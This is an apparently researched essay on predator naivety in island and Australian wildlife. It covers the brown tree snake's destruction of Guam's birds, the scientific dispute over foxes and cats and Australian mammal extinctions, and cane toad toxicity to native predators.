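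Experience moved these iguanas from level 1 naivety to level 3. They came to treat the threat as dangerous and ran from it, but too late. Rödl and colleagues attribute this to a narrow "reaction norm", the range of behaviour that an animal's genes allow it to develop in response to experience. Rödl suggests that long escapes use so much energy that selection favoured iguanas that did not make them. If so, iguanas cannot learn to flee early enough, and only further evolution could make them wary enough. They may not have time to evolve, since cats and dogs had nearly wiped out the local population on San Cristóbal by 2006.

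### The trouble with safe havens

According to *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness*, an estimated 95% of bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 have occurred on islands, largely because island species are vulnerable to introduced predators and human hunters. An introduced snake devastated Guam's forest birds, for example. Yet conservationists now move threatened animals to predator-free islands or put them behind fences that keep predators out.

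Conservationists move threatened animals to havens free of introduced predators because these predators are almost impossible to eradicate from open country. *Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti‐predator traits* notes that introduced predators have contributed to the extinction of nearly 150 species of birds, reptiles and mammals. Havens have saved several mammal species from extinction, and populations in them often grow quickly. But according to the same paper, the loss of defences in havens often lowers the animals' survival when conservationists release them elsewhere. Science News' *In a conservation catch-22, efforts to save quolls might endanger them* describes this dilemma in quolls.

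How much the loss of fear matters depends on what the haven is for. If the animals will stay there permanently, it may do them little harm unless a predator gets in. If the haven is meant to supply animals for release, each generation raised in safety may be less suitable. Managers could train the animals or expose them to some predators before release, but training has to give them something they can develop further. Blumstein and colleagues hoped that training could sharpen the Kawau wallabies' crude fear of large animals, since conservationists planned to return some of the wallabies to South Australia.

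Some conservationists see havens as temporary refuges until someone finds a way to remove foxes and cats from the mainland. Release might still be unsafe after that, because animals in havens can also lose their fear of predators that their ancestors knew well. The island quolls had stopped avoiding the scent of dingoes, which have lived in Australia for about 3,500 years.

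## How did one snake empty Guam's forests of birds?

Guam is an American island in the western Pacific, 45 kilometres long and more than 2,000 kilometres from New Guinea. In 1945 no animal there lived by hunting birds and lizards in the trees at night. The brown tree snake arrived a few years later. It is a slender climber, up to three metres long, from Australia, New Guinea and nearby islands. According to Fritts and Rodda (1998), in *The Role of Introduced Species in the Degradation of Island Ecosystems*, it probably came in war equipment that Americans salvaged from the New Guinea area. The snake hides by day, so the people who loaded and unloaded the cargo may never have seen it.

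Snakes first became noticeable near the harbour in the south, and their numbers slowly built up outward from there. In the 1960s wildlife officials noticed that the southern third of the island had no birds. By the end of the 1970s the southern two-thirds had none. By 1985 most bird species had disappeared or survived only in small pockets at the northern tip (Rodda, Fritts and Chiszar, 1997, *The Disappearance of Guam's Wildlife*).

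Bird numbers fell quickly once the decline reached an area. Wiles, Bart and colleagues (2003), in *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake*, concluded that snakes had severely affected 22 of the 25 resident bird species, and that 12 had probably stopped breeding on the main island. Declines of 90% or more took an average of 8.9 years along roadside survey routes and 1.6 years at one forest site. At a constant rate, about 23% of the remaining birds were lost each year along the roads and 76% in the forest.

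Other animals disappeared too, including two of the three native bat species, although nobody knows whether snakes killed those two. By 1990 most of Guam's forests had only three native vertebrate species left, all of them small lizards.

### The search for a disease

Biologists mainly suspected pesticide or an introduced disease. The military had sprayed DDT heavily during and after the war, but most suspicion fell on disease because avian malaria had devastated Hawaii's native birds. Guam's wildlife division hired Julie Savidge, a doctoral student, to find the pathogen. According to *And will birds sing?*, Kennedy's biography of Savidge, when she asked to look into other causes as well, her supervisor told her to do it in her own time because the funding was for disease.

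Savidge (1986) describes the search for a disease in *The Role of Disease and Predation in The Decline of Guam's Avifauna*. She and her collaborators examined 105 dead birds and tested live ones for viruses, bacteria and parasites. They also brought in healthy birds from the United States mainland and the nearby island of Saipan, leaving 106 exposed to insects and other carriers of disease and protecting 80. About a third received a drug that suppresses the immune system, which should have made any infection easier to detect. The exposed birds died no more often than the protected ones, and the team found no disease that could explain the decline.

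The timing of the losses fit the pesticide theory poorly. Most occurred in the 1980s, when contamination should have been fading, and Fritts and Rodda found no species whose disappearance anyone had linked to pesticides.

Guam's residents pointed Savidge toward the snake. She published a questionnaire in the local newspaper, and a colleague took it from door to door. The questions were mostly about disease, but many of the 300 people who replied complained about a snake that raided their chicken and pigeon coops at night.

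Savidge then tested whether snakes were killing birds in the places where birds had vanished. She hung traps one to three metres above the ground, each with live quail inside and a hinged door that let a predator in but not out. She set 15 to 30 traps at each of seven sites and left them out for up to 14 days. The Ecological Society of America's *Brown Tree Snakes and Bird Extinctions on the Island of Guam* describes this design. *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* (Savidge, 1987) reports that snakes took exceptionally high numbers of quail where wild birds had declined and few or none where wild bird populations were stable.

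The traps showed that snakes could find birds quickly, but not that Guam's birds were naive. The birds in the traps were quail, which are not native to Guam, and a trapped quail cannot escape even if it recognises a snake.

Rodda and colleagues list six lines of evidence in Savidge's case against the snake:

1. The birds retreated north on roughly the same schedule as the snakes spread north.
2. The snake is an efficient predator of the species that declined.
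3. There was little or no evidence for pesticides, disease or habitat loss as the cause.
4. Introduced birds declined along with native ones, so the newcomers were not simply displacing the natives.
5. The snake was unexpectedly common on Guam.
6. Similar islands nearby that lacked the snake had no comparable losses.

The snake's spread did not perfectly match the timing of the birds' decline. A biologist caught a snake at the far northern end of the island in 1968, more than a decade before residents there noticed any. Island swiftlets, small birds that roost in caves, disappeared from the north first, when the other birds were disappearing from the south. Fritts and Rodda answer that residents probably noticed the snakes only once they were relatively abundant, and that swiftlets lasted in the north until about 1980, when snakes were well established there. The comparison with other islands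 is stronger evidence that the snake was responsible. Saipan, for instance, had also been through the war and had the same introduced shrew, but it kept its birds.

### Why experts doubted it, and what the delay cost

Savidge presented her evidence to the American Ornithologists' Union in 1983. Doug Pratt, an expert on Pacific birds, objected that he had never seen a snake on Guam. "Were you out at night?" she asked. A reviewer, Marshall, wrote in 1985 that "few could believe that a mere snake was that efficient a predator". The biologist Jared Diamond responded to her conclusion with a column in *Nature* promoting the pesticide theory.

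Much of this scepticism was reasonable. No reptile was known to have done such damage before. Snakes eat rarely and breed slowly, and their numbers usually follow those of their prey rather than driving prey numbers down. Large snakes that live away from water seldom exceed a few per hectare. The brown tree snake was also very hard to see, because it moves slowly through foliage in the dark. Researchers later marked and recaptured snakes to estimate their density and found a peak of about 100 per hectare, which convinced many sceptics.

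Pratt's position was harder to defend. Savidge invited him to dinner to ask what data would change his mind, and Kennedy reports that Pratt told her none would.

Experts could have become suspicious much earlier. According to Rodda and Savidge (2007), in *Biology and Impacts of Pacific Island Invasive Species*, the snake spread across Guam for two decades with little public or professional recognition. People at first mistook it for the Philippine rat snake and did not consider it a problem. Many poultry keepers knew it was one, but biologists did not have their losses as evidence until Savidge asked about them.

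Nobody knows how many species a faster diagnosis would have saved. It might not have saved the birds in the forests, because even in 1998 snake control was limited to areas around ports, airports and cargo depots. But it could have given biologists more time to catch birds for breeding. An extra year matters a great deal at a site that loses 90% of its birds in 1.6 years. The Guam rail and the Guam kingfisher survived in captivity after disappearing from the island, but the Guam flycatcher, which lived nowhere else, is extinct.

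### How could so few birds feed so many snakes?

Rodda and colleagues estimated how many birds Guam's forests could have held by adding up the highest density recorded for each species. The total, about 26 birds per hectare, is probably too high, because no single place is likely to have held every species at its maximum. With about 100 snakes per hectare, there would have been roughly four snakes for every bird. If each snake had eaten just one bird every four years, the snakes would have killed 25 birds per hectare each year, nearly the whole population.

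Those 26 birds would have weighed about 0.8 kilograms in total, or 15 to 25% of the weight of the snakes at their peak. According to Rodda and colleagues, a predator population can in theory sustain itself if its prey weighs four times as much in total. In one population of garter snakes in Ohio, the prey weighed 67 times as much. By the four-to-one ratio, Guam's birds amounted to about 4 to 6% of the prey the snakes needed.

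The snakes lived mainly on other animals. Fritts and Rodda estimated the weight of the main prey left in northern Guam's forests in the mid-1990s, after the birds had gone:

| Prey | Origin | Kilograms per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Curious skink | Introduced after the war | 16 |
| Blue-tailed skink | Native | 6 |
| Black rat | Introduced | 3 |
| House gecko | Native or introduced in prehistory | 2.5 |
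| Mourning gecko | Native | 2.5 |
| Mutilating gecko | Introduced in prehistory | 0.5 |
| Polynesian rat | Introduced | 0.2 |

By then the snakes averaged about 3 kilograms per hectare, so their prey outweighed them about ten to one. The two clearly native species made up 8.5 kilograms of that prey, less than three times the snakes' weight. If the four-to-one rule is even roughly right, native prey alone could not have supported that many snakes.

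A predator that depends on one kind of prey usually declines when that prey becomes scarce, which gives the survivors a chance to recover. Guam's birds had no such chance, because the snakes could live on lizards and rats and still eat any bird they came across. Lizards also fed the snakes as they grew. By the 1990s, small snakes ate geckos and skinks, medium-sized ones ate almost nothing but a species called the curious skink, and the largest switched to warm-blooded prey. Because skinks were abundant, young snakes kept growing large enough to eat birds.

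The curious skink cannot explain the first bird losses, because it became abundant in the 1970s and 1980s, when birds had already gone from the south. Shrews and green anoles, a kind of climbing lizard, reached Guam in the 1950s and probably helped to feed the snakes before then. Lizards are naturally dense on remote islands. Fritts and Rodda compared studies of lizard communities and found an average of 16.3 kilograms of lizards per hectare on 15 oceanic islands, compared with 0.63 kilograms at 23 tropical mainland sites. So the snake would have found plenty of food on Guam even without introduced prey, although the introductions added greatly to it.

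### Were Guam's birds naive?

Fritts and Rodda weigh four explanations for the scale of the disaster. The first is naivety, since Guam's animals had evolved with almost no predators and may have lacked defences that mainland species have. The second is the snake's alternative prey. The third is the snake's abilities. It hunts at night, when most songbirds cannot fly safely, climbs almost anything and eats almost anything. When the birds ran out, it began to hunt on the ground and by day. The fourth is that Guam was unusually vulnerable, with a mild climate and a dense lizard population.

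The last two explanations also fit other snakes and other islands. At least 20 related snakes share the traits that made the brown tree snake so destructive, and its slow breeding should have limited the damage. Other tropical islands have the same climate and abundance of lizards. Fritts and Rodda conclude that lack of coevolution was probably a major cause and that introduced prey made the damage much worse. In their account, the two causes work together, because the introduced species could feed the snakes indefinitely only if their long experience with snakes helped them survive being hunted.

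The main evidence for naivety is that no introduced species is known to have died out on Guam during this period, while almost all the native ones either did or came close. But experience of snakes protected the introduced animals less well than this difference suggests.

- **Birds.** About seven of Guam's 25 resident birds were introductions. Since only three of the 25 escaped severe losses, at least four introduced species must have suffered them.
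- **Small mammals.** Savidge trapped again at places where others had trapped before the snakes came, and found 94% fewer small mammals in field habitats. In savanna, where snakes were rare, small mammals were abundant. Guam's only native mammals are bats, so the missing rats, mice and shrews were all introductions.
- **Green anoles.** This lizard comes from the south-eastern United States, where it lives among climbing snakes. In 1985 it made up 52% of the lizards in the stomachs of snakes from one area of northern Guam, but only 4.3% of the lizards that researchers caught there. It sleeps on the tips of twigs, exactly where the brown tree snake searches. It later vanished from the area.

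Where an animal slept and nested seems to have mattered more than where its ancestors came from. Wiles and colleagues found that a bird's survival was best predicted by its ability to nest and roost where snakes were uncommon. Swiftlets lasted in one cave because the snakes apparently could not climb its smooth ceiling, and starlings lasted in towns. Large clutches also helped, but a large body only delayed a species' disappearance.

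This finding doesn't rule out naivety. If all the native birds were equally naive, naivety could still explain why so many died, but not why some outlasted others. The number of snakes could also explain why so many died. Birds in New Guinea and Australia have lived with the brown tree snake for a very long time, but lizards there are only a fifth to a quarter as abundant as on Guam, so those birds probably face far fewer snakes. Nobody knows how well they would cope with 100 snakes per hectare.

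A direct test would compare how native birds respond to the snake and to something harmless. Fritts and Rodda wrote in 1998 that nobody had tested the defences of Guam's animals, except for one study of geckos. In that study, the biologist Earl Campbell simulated a predator's approach in 1996 and found that native mourning geckos fled 37% of the time, while house geckos, which people probably brought to Guam in prehistoric times, fled 76% of the time. Yet the mourning gecko is one of the three lizards that still live all over the island, perhaps because it is too small to interest most snakes.

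Savidge kept six bridled white-eyes, small songbirds that sleep side by side, in an aviary. One night a snake got in and ate three of them, while the other three stayed on the branch beside its snout. Rodda and colleagues take this as a sign that Guam's white-eyes never evolved to wake or fly off when a snake eats a neighbour. They may be right, but this was one incident in a cage, with no birds from places with snakes for comparison, and the survivors may have been asleep or afraid to fly in the dark. Biologists can no longer test Guam's lost populations, but they could still test related birds on islands without the snake.

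Naivety is therefore a plausible part of the explanation for Guam's bird losses, but no one has demonstrated it. There is much better evidence that snakes killed the birds and that other prey kept the snakes numerous as the birds declined.

### Guam's birds since the collapse

Ten of Guam's twelve native forest bird species have disappeared from the island, according to the American Ornithological Society's *Tracking Guam's Snake Survivors*. The Micronesian starling persists mainly on Andersen Air Force Base, a built-up area in the north. Starlings become much more vulnerable when they leave the nest. Researchers tracked 461 fledglings between 2019 and 2022, and 294 died. Snakes killed 58% of those and cats 30% (Virginia Tech, 2024). Snakes therefore killed roughly 37% of all tracked fledglings, in a place where starlings do comparatively well.

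About half of the birds that snakes killed were covered in saliva but not eaten, apparently because the snakes could not swallow them. This may help explain why a large body delayed a species' disappearance but did not prevent it. It also means that a snake's appetite doesn't limit how many birds it kills.

The snakes have also reached Cocos Island, two kilometres off Guam's southern coast. It was one of the two sites where Savidge had found stable bird populations in the 1980s. Biologists discovered snakes there in 2020 and tried the methods they use on Guam. They put out 1,250 poisoned baits and watched them with cameras. Coconut crabs and monitor lizards took most of the baits, and the cameras recorded no snakes taking any. Live prey was abundant on the island, and well-fed snakes have little reason to eat carrion. The food supply that lets snakes multiply may therefore also make them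 harder to remove.

The Guam kingfisher, or sihek, disappeared from the wild in 1988 and for decades lived only in captivity. In 2024 conservationists released nine birds on Palmyra Atoll, thousands of kilometres east of Guam, and pairs there laid eggs the following year. Palmyra is outside the sihek's native range, so the bird is an introduced species there. The birds are safe from snakes on Palmyra but cannot gain experience of them. Returning the sihek to Guam would still depend on people controlling the snakes.

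## Did foxes and cats wipe out Australian mammals, and was naivety the cause?

Unlike Guam's birds, which had evolved with almost no predators, Australia's mammals had plenty of experience with them, including quolls, Tasmanian devils, wedge-tailed eagles and, for the past few thousand years, dingoes. Yet at least 40 of the roughly 340 land mammal species present when Europeans colonised Australia in 1788 have died out. That is more than a third of all mammal extinctions worldwide in modern times, according to Woinarski, Legge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*.

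Cats arrived with the first colonists and had spread across the whole continent by the 1890s. *Yes, feral cats and foxes really have driven many Australian mammals*, by Woinarski, Ritchie and colleagues, dates the first fox introductions to the 1830s, but foxes became established only after further introductions in the 1870s. They now occupy about 70% of the continent and are absent from the tropical north and from Tasmania. Losses were heaviest among desert species and among mammals weighing between 35 grams and 5.5 kilograms. Ecologists call this the critical weight range, and animals of that size are good prey for cats and foxes.

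Most Australian ecologists blame foxes and cats for most of the mammal losses. Many have also assumed that naivety made the mammals easy prey, which is a separate claim.

### Three tests of the case against foxes and cats

Wallach and Lundgren (2025), in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, argued that ecologists had relied largely on expert opinion in accepting that foxes and cats wiped out Australian mammals. They tested the claim in three ways.

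If foxes or cats wiped out a population, the population must have disappeared after the predator arrived. Wallach and Lundgren compared the last confirmed records of 164 local populations, from 52 species, with maps of the predators' estimated spread. Of the populations whose loss experts blame on foxes, 35% were last recorded before the earliest estimated arrival of foxes, and the dates for another 8% were too vague to tell. Of those blamed on cats, only 1% were last recorded before the earliest estimated arrival of cats, but the dates for 18% were too vague to tell.

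Wallach and Lundgren found 331 studies of the threatened species that experts say foxes or cats endanger. Many showed only that a predator had eaten the animal, not whether the prey population shrank. Others compared native mammal numbers with and without poison baiting but did not count the predators, which baiting does not always reduce. For 76% of the species attributed to foxes and 80% of those attributed to cats, they found no supporting study with data on both predator and prey populations. About half of the studies that had such data did not support the claim.

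This is a demanding standard. The review's companion website lists several studies in which cats killed bilbies, which are long-eared burrowing marsupials, but the verdict there is still that no study has found a negative association between cats and bilby populations.

Wallach and Lundgren pooled 45 correlations between predator and prey numbers, covering 14 threatened species. A correlation ranges from −1, when one number always falls as the other rises, to 1, when the two always rise together. For foxes the average was about −0.4, so threatened mammals tended to be scarcer where there were more foxes. This pattern held across places but not over time. For cats the average was about 0.2, too weak to count as a relationship.

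Wallach and Lundgren concluded that nobody knows what caused the extinctions, but they did not rule out foxes and cats. They accept that some of the evidence implicating these predators is good. They find the concentration of losses in the critical weight range most compelling, although some studies dispute this pattern. They also see reasonable evidence that cats suppress the brush-tailed rabbit rat on the Tiwi Islands, off the northern coast.

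### Does a last record date an extinction?

Woinarski and colleagues replied that the last record of a species doesn't reliably show when it died out. Naturalists seldom visited the deserts where most of the extinct species lived, so animals could survive there unrecorded for decades. Cats and foxes could also live in a district for years before anyone recorded them. Both gaps make the native mammals seem to have vanished before the predators came.

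First Nations people who lived in these deserts often remembered native mammals surviving long after scientists last recorded them, but only 9 of the 178 dates in the review's data came from such accounts. European naturalists also witnessed some of the losses. The collector Charles Hoy wrote in the 1920s that most native mammals had disappeared from the Eyre Peninsula in South Australia, where foxes had been plentiful for only three or four years, and he blamed foxes and cats.

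Woinarski and colleagues also reanalysed the review's data, after removing what they considered errors and the records that Wallach and Lundgren had marked as uncertain. On average, the last record of a native species came 41 years after cats arrived and 4 years after foxes did. The uncertainty for foxes ranges from about 2 years before their arrival to 11 years after it, so these dates can't show whether foxes usually came first. They suggest this may be because cats had already eliminated many populations, or because foxes eliminated populations too quickly for the dates to show it. Bettongs, which are small relatives of kangaroos, disappeared from each district of New South Wales within five years of the fox's arrival.

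The reanalysis largely resolves the timing objection for cats, but the two sides were closer on this than their conclusions suggest. Wallach and Lundgren had also found hardly any populations that clearly disappeared before cats arrived. They counted vague dates as failing to support the hypothesis, while one of the rebuttal's graphs favours the hypothesis by using the earliest possible arrival date for cats. Even if cats always arrived before the mammals disappeared, this would not prove that cats were responsible, because Europeans also brought livestock and rabbits and disrupted Aboriginal people's use of fire to manage the land.

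### Why more cats can mean more prey

The rebuttal also rejects the idea that native mammals should always be scarcer where there are more predators. In inland Australia, predators and native mammals both multiply after rain. Suppose a wet year raises a district's cats from 10 to 30 and its native mice from 1,000 to 3,000. Suppose also that there would have been 9,000 mice without cats. Cats and mice have increased together, even though the cats have kept the mice to a third of the number there would otherwise have been. Cats may also gather where prey is plentiful and become scarce where they have already eaten most of it.

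So the missing correlation for cats does little to show that they were not to blame. But if a harmful predator can produce a positive correlation, a negative one or none, these correlations are weak evidence for either side, and that includes the negative result for foxes.

### Islands and fences

Better evidence comes from islands that neither foxes nor cats had reached. Some mammals survived there but vanished from the whole mainland. Woinarski and colleagues list four such species, each with a close relative that had no island population and is now extinct.

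| Survived on islands | Extinct relative |
|---|---|
| Greater stick-nest rat | Lesser stick-nest rat |
| Burrowing bettong | Desert bettong |
| Shark Bay bandicoot | Desert bandicoot |
| Rufous hare-wallaby | Central hare-wallaby |

Wallach and Lundgren had anticipated this argument, pointing out that an island without foxes may also have escaped rabbits, livestock or disease. According to the rebuttal, cats and foxes invaded the entire mainland range of all eight species, while other threats varied greatly from place to place. If one of those threats had been the main cause, some mainland populations should have escaped it.

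In something close to an experiment, people have also removed the predators and put the native mammals back. Australia now has 140 island and fenced havens, holding 250 populations of 27 susceptible species. In some projects, managers released the same species inside a fence and in similar habitat outside it. The animals flourished inside but failed to establish outside.

Wallach and Lundgren argue that these failed reintroductions are irrelevant to extinction, because newly released animals are a poor guide to how an established wild population would fare, and because native predators also cause reintroductions to fail. They have a point, since a released animal doesn't know the area and may have lost some of its fear in captivity or on an island. But Woinarski and colleagues are right that removing a suspected cause is one of the best ways to test it.

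The objection doesn't apply to the plains rat, which Wallach and Lundgren discuss themselves. Wild plains rats were regularly present inside a fence that rats could cross but foxes and cats could not, and they abruptly became rare outside it. Wallach and Lundgren accept that the predators were evidently the reason, but add that a single site can't explain why a whole species is threatened.

They also doubt that foxes and cats would keep hunting a species once it became rare, because most predators with a varied diet switch to more common prey. But Guam's snakes kept killing birds while eating mainly other animals, and foxes can behave similarly. Foxes that broke into fenced reserves killed between 36% and 77% of the burrowing bettongs there, even when rabbits outnumbered the bettongs 700 to one.

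Evidence from a large unfenced area supports the same conclusion. In 1995 a virus escaped and killed most of the rabbits in much of Australia. Cats and foxes then declined, and several threatened desert mammals spread and became more numerous. Wallach and Lundgren's review did not discuss this recovery. However, fewer rabbits would also have left more plants for native mammals to eat and shelter in, which could also explain the recovery.

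Cats and foxes probably caused many of the extinctions. They did not cause all of them, and Woinarski and colleagues set aside nine of the 40 species, including the thylacine, which they attribute to hunting or disease. Wallach and Lundgren are right that the evidence for particular species is often thin, and the rebuttal doesn't really answer their count of species without population studies. Instead, it treats the second test as a prediction that controlling predators will increase native mammals, and cites programmes in which that happened.

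The dispute has continued outside the journals. The Biodiversity Council's *Cats and foxes did it* (2026), a press release for the rebuttal, accused Wallach and Lundgren of "denialism" and said no journal should have published their case. Wallach and Lundgren returned to the subject in a magazine article, *Reigning cats and foxes* (2026), which mentions the rebuttal. Later that year, the Biodiversity Council's *Denialism doesn’t change the reality that roaming pet cats are a scourge* restated the case against cats and foxes, but it is mostly about pets and adds no new answer to the review.

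### Did the mammals recognise foxes and cats?

Wallach and Lundgren also argued that there is no evidence for naivety as the mechanism, and the rebuttal doesn't address this. The biologist Alexandra Carthey co-wrote both the rebuttal and one of the main studies that Wallach and Lundgren cite against naivety. The two papers are consistent, because foxes and cats could have caused the extinctions whether or not their prey recognised them.

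That study is the meta-analysis of 94 responses to predator cues by Banks, Carthey and Bytheway (2018), which found that Australian mammals consistently recognise foxes. The mammals also responded consistently to cats, but in four of the seven available studies they took risks instead of precautions. Banks and his co-authors concluded that a simple failure to recognise foxes and cats does not explain the harm these predators continue to do. Wallach and Lundgren also cite a 2024 study by Wooster and colleagues, in which small mammals responded to fox scent in much the same way in Australia as in Israel and the United States, where foxes are native.

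These results suggest that any naivety is more likely to be at level 2 (the wrong kind of response) or level 3 (a response that doesn't work) than at level 1. Scent experiments are poorly suited to detecting either, because they don't involve actual attacks by foxes. To demonstrate level 3, researchers would need to know how often attacks succeed and whether prey with more experience of foxes escape more often.

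The responses to cats are harder to classify. Taking risks near the smell of a cat looks like level 2, but it could also be level 1 if the animal approaches a strange smell without knowing that it means danger. The animal may also be inspecting a danger it recognises. Seven studies are too few to tell these possibilities apart.

Foxes and cats could also wipe out a species that recognises them as predators, if it breeds too slowly to replace the animals they kill. Katherine Moseby, who co-wrote the rebuttal, says in the Biodiversity Council release that many native animals are "quite defenceless" because they did not evolve with predators like cats and foxes. She adds that most of them breed too slowly to make up for heavy losses.

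### Bandicoots, dogs and cats

Bandicoots come out of the bush at night to dig for food in Sydney's gardens, leaving cone-shaped holes in the lawns. In *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species*, Carthey and Banks used these holes to study how bandicoots respond to pets. They delivered 2,000 questionnaires to homes near national parks and received 227 replies. After excluding yards that were paved or closed to bandicoots, they compared 97 yards without pets, 52 with dogs and 36 with cats.

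Yards with dogs were less likely to have any bandicoot holes, and fresh holes appeared there less often and in smaller numbers. Yards with cats did not differ from yards without pets. Most owners usually kept their pets indoors at night, so the dogs were probably not simply chasing the bandicoots away.

Dogs and cats reached Sydney with Europeans about 200 years ago. Carthey and Banks suggest that bandicoots avoid dogs because their ancestors lived for thousands of years with the dingo, a very close relative of the dog. On this view, bandicoots have not yet had time to learn or evolve the same caution toward cats.

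Dogs and cats may also pose different risks, as Carthey and Banks acknowledge. If a dog stays in its own yard, a bandicoot can avoid it by feeding next door. But cats roam, so avoiding a cat's own yard may not make the bandicoot any safer. Even a bandicoot that recognised both predators perfectly might therefore avoid only the yards with dogs.

*Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* tested the dingo explanation in Hobart, Tasmania, because dingoes never reached Tasmania. If experience with dingoes taught Sydney's bandicoots to avoid dogs, Tasmania's bandicoots should not avoid them. Among the survey's 548 participants, those with a dog or a cat were about as likely to report bandicoots or their droppings as those without. More than 25 residents reported that their pets had killed bandicoots, so the pets were a real danger.

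This result fits the dingo explanation, and cats' roaming can't explain why Tasmanian bandicoots would ignore dogs. But the two surveys measured different signs. The Hobart researchers left out holes, because residents might have confused them with other animals' diggings, and asked about sightings and droppings instead. Dogs had no detectable effect on sightings in either city, but they did affect holes in Sydney. The difference between the cities therefore depends on comparing holes in Sydney with droppings in Hobart.

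Failing to avoid cats does not always lead to extinction, either. The eastern barred bandicoot, one of the two species around Hobart, still lives alongside cats in Tasmania, which has no foxes. Wallach and Lundgren report that it lived with cats on the mainland for more than 150 years before it disappeared there.

### The species nobody can test

Researchers can test only the mammals that still exist, and the most naive species may have died out first. Suppose that when foxes arrived in a region, ten of its mammal species recognised them and ten did not. Foxes then wiped out two of the species that recognised them and eight of those that did not. Of the ten species left to test, eight would recognise foxes. A researcher might conclude that naivety had little to do with the losses, even though eight of the ten lost species had been naive.

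Woinarski and colleagues call this an "extinction filter" and use it to explain why surviving mammals may respond only weakly to predator control, but it applies equally to tests of fear. Filtering can also happen within a species, because the least wary animals may die first and leave a warier population behind. The 94 responses to predator cues are therefore good evidence about living mammals but much weaker evidence about those that foxes and cats met when they first arrived.

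Wallach and Lundgren note that there is no evidence that threatened species respond less to introduced predators than other species do. Threatened species are probably a better guide to the extinct ones than common species are, but they too have survived the introduced predators.

Island populations that never met cats or foxes could stand in for the extinct mammals, since neither predator has killed off their naive individuals. But an isolated population may have lost defences that its mainland relatives kept, as the tammar wallabies in New Zealand did, so it could make the extinct mammals look more naive than they were.

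Written accounts provide little of the missing evidence, because many of the species disappeared more than a century ago, before anyone described how they lived. One exception is a small bettong on St Francis Island, off South Australia, which used to hop into the homestead and eat scraps from the table. People released cats to get rid of it, and the cats wiped it out. These bettongs were clearly tame toward people, but the Galápagos iguanas show that tameness toward people is a poor guide to whether an animal recognises its other enemies.

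## Why did cane toads kill so many Australian predators?

Foxes and cats spread across most of Australia before anyone was counting the native mammals. Cane toads are still spreading, so biologists have been able to count predators in a place before and after toads arrive. Toads also differ from the invaders in the earlier cases because they are the prey rather than the predator.

The cane toad comes from Central and South America, and its body can be more than 23 centimetres long. In 1935 people released it in the sugar cane fields of north-eastern Australia to control beetles, but it failed to control them. It spread quickly west across the tropics to Western Australia and more slowly south along the east coast. It now occupies more than 1.2 million square kilometres, according to *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads (Rhinella marina)* (Pettit, Crowther and colleagues,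 2021). Australia has many native frogs but no native toads, so its frog-eating predators had no experience of toad poison.

### How the poison works

A toad makes and stores most of its poison in two large parotoid glands behind its eyes, and smaller glands in its skin produce more. The main toxins, called bufadienolides, kill by blocking a pump that almost every animal cell depends on.

1. The sodium-potassium pump sits in the cell's outer membrane. In each cycle it moves three sodium ions out of the cell and two potassium ions in, as *The function and evolutionary significance of a triplicated Na,K-ATPase gene* describes.
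2. This keeps sodium scarce inside the cell and potassium plentiful. Nerve and muscle cells need the difference in order to fire and contract.
3. The toxin binds to the pump and blocks the exchange, so sodium builds up inside the cell.
4. Heart muscle cells use the inward pull on sodium to push calcium out. As sodium builds up, calcium does too.
5. Calcium makes muscle contract. The heart at first beats harder, then irregularly, and may stop.

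Foxglove contains toxins that act on the same pump, and doctors have used small doses of such plants to treat heart failure since the 1700s.

### Why Asian monitors can eat toads

Monitors are hunting lizards, and the largest Australian species grow to about two metres. Monitors in Asia and Africa have long lived with toads and resist their poison. In *Isolation breeds naivety*, Ujvari, Mun and colleagues (2013) traced the difference between these monitors and Australian ones to the 12 amino acids of the pump that the toxin targets. Four Asian and three African species had identical gene sequences for these amino acids. All 11 Australian species also matched one another, but differed from the others by four letters of DNA, which changed three of the 12 amino acids.

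The researchers then put each version into human kidney cells. Cells with the Australian version were about 3,000 times less resistant to bufalin, one of the toad toxins. This figure is for cells in a dish, and a living lizard's resistance also depends on how its body absorbs and breaks down the toxin.

Australian monitors seem to have lost their ancestors' resistance to toad poison. In *Widespread convergence in toxin resistance by predictable molecular evolution*, Ujvari, Casewell and colleagues (2015) found evidence that monitors reverted to the susceptible form after moving into areas without toads. They concluded that resistance is a disadvantage where the poison is absent. If so, this is relaxed selection acting on a single molecule.

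Frogs of the genus *Leptodactylus*, from the cane toad's native region, provide evidence of that drawback. They have two copies of the pump gene, one of which produces a pump that resists toad toxins. *Molecular Screening for Potential Resistance to Toxic Invasive Prey* (Tobe, Izawa and Inoue-Murayama, 2026) describes experiments in which two changes to the pump greatly increased its resistance but impaired its normal work. Ten other changes in the resistant copy made up for much of the damage.

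Toad-eating reptiles have separately evolved similar pairs of changes to the pump at least four times. Most Australian lizards and snakes that might eat a toad lack such protection and are highly susceptible to the poison, according to Pinch, Madsen and Ujvari (2017), in *No signs of Na+/K+-ATPase adaptations to an invasive exotic toxic prey*. The exceptions tend to belong to lineages that reached Australia recently from Asia, where toads are common. Llewelyn, Choyce and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioural responses of an Australian colubrid snake (Dendrelaphis punctulatus)*, note that these predators have coped better with the invasion. One is the keelback, a frog-eating snake that is highly resistant to the poison. How naive an Australian predator is to toads therefore depends partly on how long ago its ancestors left Asia.

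### How many predators died?

Doody, Green and colleagues (2009), in *Population-level declines in Australian predators caused by an invasive species*, surveyed reptiles every year from 2001 to 2007 as toads moved through northern Australia. At their two sites, numbers changed as follows:

| Reptile | Change in numbers |
|---|---|
| Yellow-spotted monitor | Down 83–96% |
| Mitchell's water monitor | Down 71–97% |
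| Mertens' water monitor | Down 87–93% |
| Freshwater crocodile | No significant decline |
| Gilbert's dragon, a smaller lizard | Up 23–26% |

The researchers did find several dead crocodiles with toads in their stomachs, but too few had died to reduce the population measurably.

Crocodiles fared much worse on the Victoria River, in drier country. Letnic, Webb and Shine (2008), in *Invasive cane toads (Bufo marinus) cause mass mortality of freshwater crocodiles*, found that crocodile density fell by as much as 77% after toads arrived. They suggest that crocodiles in drier areas have less prey besides toads. The toads there also gather along the main river to avoid drying out, while in wetter country they can spread out among many small pools.

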